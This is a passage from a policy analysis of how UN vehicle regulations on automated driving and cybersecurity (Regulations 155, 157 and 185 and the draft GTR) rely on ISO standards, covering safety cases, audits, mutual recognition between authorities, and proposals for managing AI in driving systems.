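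The reference to ISO/PAS 21448, which the regulation required assessors to know, was also out of date when this version took effect in January 2023. The full standard had replaced that 2019 preliminary specification in June 2022 and extended its scope to all levels of automation.

The regulation is stricter about test equipment. A standard for a test dummy is easier to write into law than one for a safety process, because an inspector can measure the dummy. The pedestrian dummy has to match ISO 19206-2:2018, although authorities may accept other tools with comparable characteristics. For motorcycles, the regulation cites ISO CD 19206-5, then still a committee draft, and allows a real motorcycle instead.

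### The safety case in Regulation 185

Regulation 185 covers far more kinds of vehicle and road than Regulation 157, which deals with automated lane keeping, so a few formulas could not describe safe driving in all of them. Regulation 185 relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service. Regulation 157 already requires a safety management system, including independent internal audits and suitable arrangements with suppliers, but combines it with numerical rules like the one for cut-ins. Sidley's lawyers called the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR.

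In the motorway example, the safety case might include the claim that the system handles cut-ins without unreasonable risk. The manufacturer could support this claim with an ISO 26262 analysis of radar failures, an ISO 21448 analysis of glare, and test results from scenarios chosen with ISO 34502. If most results come from simulation, the manufacturer also has to show that the simulation is credible. According to Sidley, the authority may then ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Regulation 157 is more restrictive about simulation, which cannot replace its prescribed track and road tests.

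None of this makes the ISO standards compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the binding texts mention no ISO standard, although a summary could omit a minor citation. The proposals to list standards by name are for the separate guidance document. If the binding text names none, an authority has to judge a manufacturer's radar analysis by whether it supports the safety case, regardless of the method used.

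The careful driver remains a benchmark, but without a prescribed model. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which a manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the "competent and careful human driver" standard, taking national differences into account. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer could use a reference driver, as in Regulation 157, or an approach based on how the system behaves. This flexibility suits city driving, where braking is only one of many possible responses. However, two authorities could accept different benchmarks for the same manoeuvre, and under the 1958 Agreement each would have to recognise the other's approval.

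Monitoring can show whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on real roads. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could give early warning, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers scored each indicator on how well it distinguished crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157's cut-in rule uses time to collision, so a manufacturer that monitors only that quantity could miss useful warnings.

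Systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task make the evidence harder to organise. Japan raised this problem in the drafting group in October 2026, saying that it is difficult to reproduce such a system's behaviour and find the root cause of an accident. If engineers cannot tell why the car failed to respond to a cut-in, they will struggle to identify which part of the safety case was wrong.

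### The guidance document and the Chinese standards

The group drafting the guidance for Regulation 185 and GTR 26 considered naming two Chinese standards under "References for Implementation" in the chapter on safety management. They were GB/T 34590 on functional safety and GB/T 43267 on the safety of the intended functionality, the Chinese counterparts of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The draft put both in square brackets, which usually mark unsettled text, and a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs proposed removing the brackets. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, whereas a plain "GB" standard is mandatory in China.

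The passage concerns the manufacturer's safety policy, including its principles, its governance and the way it involves staff in a safety culture. ISO 26262 is relevant here because it covers managing safety within a company as well as technical faults. Listing the Chinese standards would help a manufacturer that has organised its work around them, because it could cite the guidance instead of translating that work into ISO terms.

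Another proposal would have the introduction state that the examples are not exhaustive, definitive or compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would assess each safety case on its own merits, considering the system's features and operational design domain. That wording would make it harder for an assessor to treat the list of standards as a checklist.

GRVA submitted a version of the guidance, dated 13 November 2026, as an informal document for WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that GRVA requested an official version for possible adoption in March 2027. A new workshop on implementation, which first met on 15 October 2026, will let authorities and manufacturers compare interpretations and propose changes. Its co-chairs come from Canada, France and Japan, which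 do not all certify vehicles in the same way.

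## Cybersecurity, and the arguments over relying on industry standards

The car on the motorway could also fail to brake because somebody tampered with its software. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 deal with accidents rather than attacks. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of attack, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can do so. Authorities have used the two together for more than four years, so Regulation 155 is the best evidence of what happens when a UN rule relies on a standard.

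### Two approvals

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, treat and monitor risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, and must deal with risks from suppliers. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it.

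The manufacturer then needs type approval for each vehicle type. It must exhaustively assess the risks to that type, add proportionate protections and test them. The authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

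The regulation cites ISO/SAE 21434 in a footnote as an example of what the authority's staff should know. It does not require manufacturers to follow the standard.

### What ISO/SAE 21434 adds

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not specify a method. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, provides one, called threat analysis and risk assessment. Suppose engineers are analysing wireless updates to the braking software. They identify what needs protecting, here the integrity of the update, and the harm that would follow if an attacker corrupted it. They rate that harm from negligible to severe. They trace the paths an attacker could take, such as stealing the key that signs updates, and rate how feasible each one is. They combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

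ISO 26262 specifies the table that turns ratings into a safety level, but ISO/SAE 21434 lets each company choose its own matrix or formula for calculating risk. Two manufacturers may therefore give the same attack different risk values.

Suppliers often provide the brake controller, but only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers agreements that divide the security work between the companies. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, which grants approvals, refers manufacturers to that clause and warns suppliers that different manufacturers may set them different requirements.

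WP.29's interpretation document links UN Regulation No. 155 to ISO/SAE 21434, requirement by requirement. Italy's transport ministry reproduces these links in *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022).

| What Regulation 155 requires | Where the interpretation document points in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|
| A management system in general | Clauses 5, 6 and 8 |
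| Coverage of development | Clauses 9, 10 and 11 |
| Coverage of production | Clause 12 |
| Coverage after production ends | Clauses 8, 13 and 14 |
| A process for identifying risks | Four requirements in clause 15 |

The document says that the standard "may be used" as a basis for evidence, and it also gives its own criteria. For instance, a manufacturer fails the requirement on organisational processes if its staff routinely bypass those processes to achieve business objectives.

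### Where the regulation and the standard differ

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, in seven groups that range from attacks on servers to weak encryption. ISO/SAE 21434 gives a method for finding threats but no compulsory list. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored risks related to the listed threats, even if it followed the standard fully. The first group covers the servers that communicate with vehicles. These servers are outside the standard's scope, although engineers may consider them when applying it.

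The annex also lists protections, including a requirement to authenticate satellite-navigation messages that proved hard to interpret. In 2022 SAE sought clarification of this requirement, and OICA and CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, commented on SAE's proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Most civil navigation signals did not carry the data a car would need to authenticate them.

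Governments can add threats to the annex of Regulation 155 without waiting for a standards committee. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed additions to cover companies that operate automated vehicles. The regulation deals with risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer, and someone who hacked its systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles.

The regulation's duties also continue until no vehicle of the type remains in operation, whereas clause 14 of the standard covers how a company ends cybersecurity support. The interpretation document accepts a process for ending support, which might include disconnecting functions that the law does not require. In May 2026 Germany asked GRVA what legal basis such duties have once production stops, and what happens if the manufacturer ceases to exist (GlobalAutoRegs), questions that no engineering standard can settle.

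### How Britain and Italy use the standard

The Vehicle Certification Agency tells manufacturers that Regulation 155 "can be closely mapped" to ISO/SAE 21434. The agency examines their management systems and interviews the people involved, and it describes this approach as very different from that of conventional regulations.

Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili does not require any ISO certificate, but a manufacturer that holds relevant ones must tell the auditors. The ministry lists ISO/SAE 21434 as a useful standard, along with ISO 26262 and the general quality standard ISO 9001. The lead auditor and the cybersecurity expert must each take a course of at least 40 hours on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434.

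The Italian auditors give each of the regulation's requirements 2, 1 or 0 points. A single 0 means failure. Otherwise, an average of 1.7 or more passes, and an average of at least 1.4 but below 1.7 leads to corrections and a second audit. A manufacturer can therefore pass with a score of 1 on up to 30% of the requirements. A company earns no points simply for complying with a clause of the standard.

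### Expertise from the regulated industry

In US docket NHTSA-2026-0034, the consultation on the draft GTR, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued for using industry's knowledge. It said that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged. It also said that manufacturers already do much of the required safety management under ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and that NHTSA should therefore accept compliance with those standards as satisfying the matching parts of the GTR. Italy's training rule supports the point about expertise, since its auditors learn the subject partly from the standard.

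However, regulated companies employ many of the people who write the standards, and they also helped to link Regulation 155 to those standards. In January 2020 the supplier Continental and ISO submitted a check of whether the draft regulation was consistent with ISO's work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. CLEPA later presented corrections to the interpretation document, and in November 2022 it joined OICA in submitting GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 links with ISO/SAE 21434:2021* (2022). The industry therefore influences both the method and the official view of what the method proves.

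SAFE (2026), a US group concerned with energy and supply-chain security, told NHTSA that unless the United States takes part in setting standards, it risks becoming a "rule-taker" and could end up with standards that entrench dependence on foreign suppliers.

Industry would still take part in the drafting if standards were kept out of the law, as OICA did when it proposed changes to Annex 5 in 2020. But governments vote on the regulation and its guidance, and they kept a compulsory list of threats. Industry's expertise is a strong reason to rely on its standards for technical methods, such as tracing an attack path, and a much weaker one for deciding how much risk the public should bear. Manufacturers have no special knowledge of that question, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

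### Speed and stale citations

By January 2025, WP.29 had amended Regulation 155 through three supplements, while ISO/SAE 21434 was still in its first edition. This case does not support the argument, often made by supporters of standards, that engineers can revise standards faster than governments can amend the law.

The interpretation document also had trouble keeping up with a single standard:

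- In December 2019 ISO and SAE submitted the draft standard to GRVA, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* shows.
- In November 2020 WP.29 endorsed the interpretation document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155*. The final standard did not yet exist.
- In June 2022, ten months after the standard's publication, WP.29 amended the document to reflect the final version, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records.
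- In June 2023 WP.29 adopted another amendment. The proposal behind it, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), updated the references to ISO/SAE 21434 again and cited ISO/PAS 5112, on auditing cybersecurity engineering.

Like Regulation 157, the regulation's January 2025 text has a footnote that cites the superseded ISO/PAS 21448. The mistake is easy to make, and AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, made it too in its comments on the GTR.

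These errors probably did little harm, because the footnote only gives examples and the interpretation document is guidance. WP.29 can also amend guidance more quickly than a regulation. The record therefore supports citing standards in guidance, but it does not show that relying on a standard keeps the rules more up to date.

### Shared evidence and mutual recognition

Authorities should find it easier to accept one another's decisions if manufacturers everywhere produce the same kind of evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants some reciprocity between countries that approve vehicles and countries where manufacturers certify their own. It suggested that NHTSA could base this on voluntary standards or on its consumer rating programme. AAMVA likewise wants countries to recognise the capabilities of an automated driving system that has demonstrated compliance with the GTR elsewhere.

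Countries also have their own standards. The draft guidance for Regulation 185 includes two Chinese standards, and in May 2026 Chinese standards bodies presented China's vehicle data security standard to GRVA, with proposals for the group to consider. A national equivalent may closely match an ISO standard at first, then diverge when either standards body revises its text.

Even authorities that use the same standard do not always rely on one another's audits. In 2023 France proposed to clarify that an authority may recognise a cybersecurity management certificate issued by another country, and WP.29 adopted the proposal. Italy's earlier method lets a manufacturer submit such a certificate to supplement its other documents. In May 2026, however, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that an authority refuse type approval unless it had issued the certificate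 itself. They wanted one authority to assess the company and the vehicle together, and they wanted to make clear which authority the manufacturer reports to.

A paper from April 2026 had objected that the change would have large consequences for companies that use several authorities, because management systems cover a manufacturer's whole organisation. It added that no such restriction applies to ISO 9001 certificates. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper under the United Kingdom's name, and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the proposal less than two weeks later.

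Regulation 155 also builds trust by requiring an authority to upload its assessment method and minimum performance levels to a shared database before it grants its first approval. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot resolve a disagreement, GRVA has to agree on a common interpretation. This process addresses the problem that, even with a common standard, two auditors can read the same evidence and reach different verdicts.

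### Optional in law, expected in practice

The Alliance also argues that regulators should set objectives and let manufacturers choose the most effective way to meet them. Naming a standard as optional appears to leave manufacturers that choice, and the wording of Regulation 155's interpretation document supports this reading.

Manufacturers may have less choice in practice, because auditors trained in ISO/SAE 21434 will probably look for evidence in that form, as with ISO 26262 under Regulation 157. Suppliers face more direct pressure, because a manufacturer can make the standard compulsory by contract, even for a company that the regulation does not bind.

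Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to use cryptographic modules "in line with consensus standards" or justify their choice. This rule is sensible for encryption, because home-made designs have a poor record. A similar rule would be harder to defend for automated driving, where engineers have had less time to find out which methods work.

Expecting companies to follow a familiar standard also has an advantage, because it avoids some of the cost of reorganizing existing safety work. The Alliance complained that fitting such work into the GTR's prescribed structure would impose substantial costs without necessarily improving the demonstration of safety. However, the Alliance's request goes further than Regulation 155. Following the standard would be enough to satisfy the matching requirement, whereas under Regulation 155 it only supplies evidence. Companies could still legally use a different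 method, but doing so would not automatically satisfy the requirement.

This shows how a standard can become the normal choice without any regulation requiring it, but it does not show that an authority has rejected a manufacturer for using another method.

### Good process and safe outcomes

A manufacturer can follow every step of a standard and still build an unsafe car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, warned that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

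The Alliance doubts that outside review would remove the subjectivity and prefers measurable performance criteria within the American system of self-certification. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria too, but also independent verification. In its survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Following a process standard does not replace passing such a test.

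The Alliance and AAMVA may also mean different things by an independent review. The Alliance would follow ISO 26262, which allows reviewers from inside the company if they are organisationally separate. AAMVA wants a third party to review the safety case and wants manufacturers to publish summaries.

The Alliance criticizes process rules, yet it asks for credit for the work companies have already done under ISO process standards. These positions are compatible only if the request is a fallback for cases where regulators insist on process rules.

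Regulation 155 is open to the same criticism. Its interpretation document says that the risk remaining after treatment should be within the manufacturer's own stated tolerance. The threats that manufacturers must consider, the listed protections and the vehicle tests limit the manufacturer's discretion, but they do not set a maximum acceptable risk.

Security outcomes are hard to measure, though. A car may go for years without an attack and still be easy to attack, and the interpretation document counts it as a failing if a manufacturer assumes its security works because no problems have come to light. Crashes are easier to count. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the automated system engaged, because crash numbers alone cannot show how safe it is. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation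 FIA, similarly describes operational experience as the "true test" and calls for rules that change as evidence accumulates. Relying on process is therefore easier to defend in Regulation 155 than in the rules for automated driving, where regulators can compare the documented evidence with what happens on the road.

### Paying to read the requirements

The copyright problem that WP.29 discussed in 2011 remains. Regulation 155 is free to read, but ISO and SAE sell ISO/SAE 21434. The interpretation document refers to the standard's requirements by numbers such as "RQ-15-01", so a reader who has not bought the standard cannot tell what the requirements are.

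The price of ISO/SAE 21434 matters little to a large manufacturer, but more to a small supplier or to a researcher who wants to check what an authority accepted. The interpretation document reduces the problem by describing good and bad practice itself, so a company can understand what the regulation requires without buying the standard. If the regulation required compliance with ISO/SAE 21434, people would have to pay to read part of the law.

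### New standards and AI systems

ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of automated driving systems with level 3 or level 4 features. According to the scope published by BSI, the British national standards body, it exempts any system that was in operation or under development before the document was published. Some of the first systems submitted for approval under Regulation 185 in 2027 may therefore be exempt from the document. They would still have to comply with the regulation, but an authority could hardly criticise a manufacturer for not applying a document that exempts its system.

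Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer of cars or lorries first approved before July 2024 could show that it had been unable to develop the vehicle under a compliant management system. It still had to demonstrate that it had considered cybersecurity adequately.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use, and would align with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and repeat approval of each model update. That would let manufacturers correct faults sooner, but authorities would rely more on the audit. An update can change how a car drives even if the company followed its process, and authorities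 still disagree about whose audits to accept under Regulation 155.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, other proposals would add standards to separate UN guidance on AI. One would use nine properties of data from ISO/PAS 8800:2024, including accuracy, representativeness and traceability. It would also have manufacturers check periodically whether the data a system encounters has drifted from the data its model was built on, and reconsider the safety argument if it has. Another would cite ISO 34502 for assessing how well tests cover the possible scenarios and ISO 34505 for generating test cases, and list the full ISO 34501 to ISO 34505 series. A third would match the depth of the work to the risk, drawing on ISO 26262's integrity levels and ISO 21448's risk assessment.

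ISO/PAS 8800 is a preliminary document, as ISO/PAS 21448 was when Regulation 155 cited it. If ISO replaces ISO/PAS 8800 with a full standard, the UN guidance will need correcting too.

Japan sees both benefits and problems in end-to-end systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task. They can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then amend the provisions where necessary.

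The existing standards work best when engineers can trace a hazard to a particular component or function, but retraining an end-to-end model to correct one error could change its behaviour elsewhere. The drafting group may have to decide what evidence to accept before engineers agree on how to produce it.
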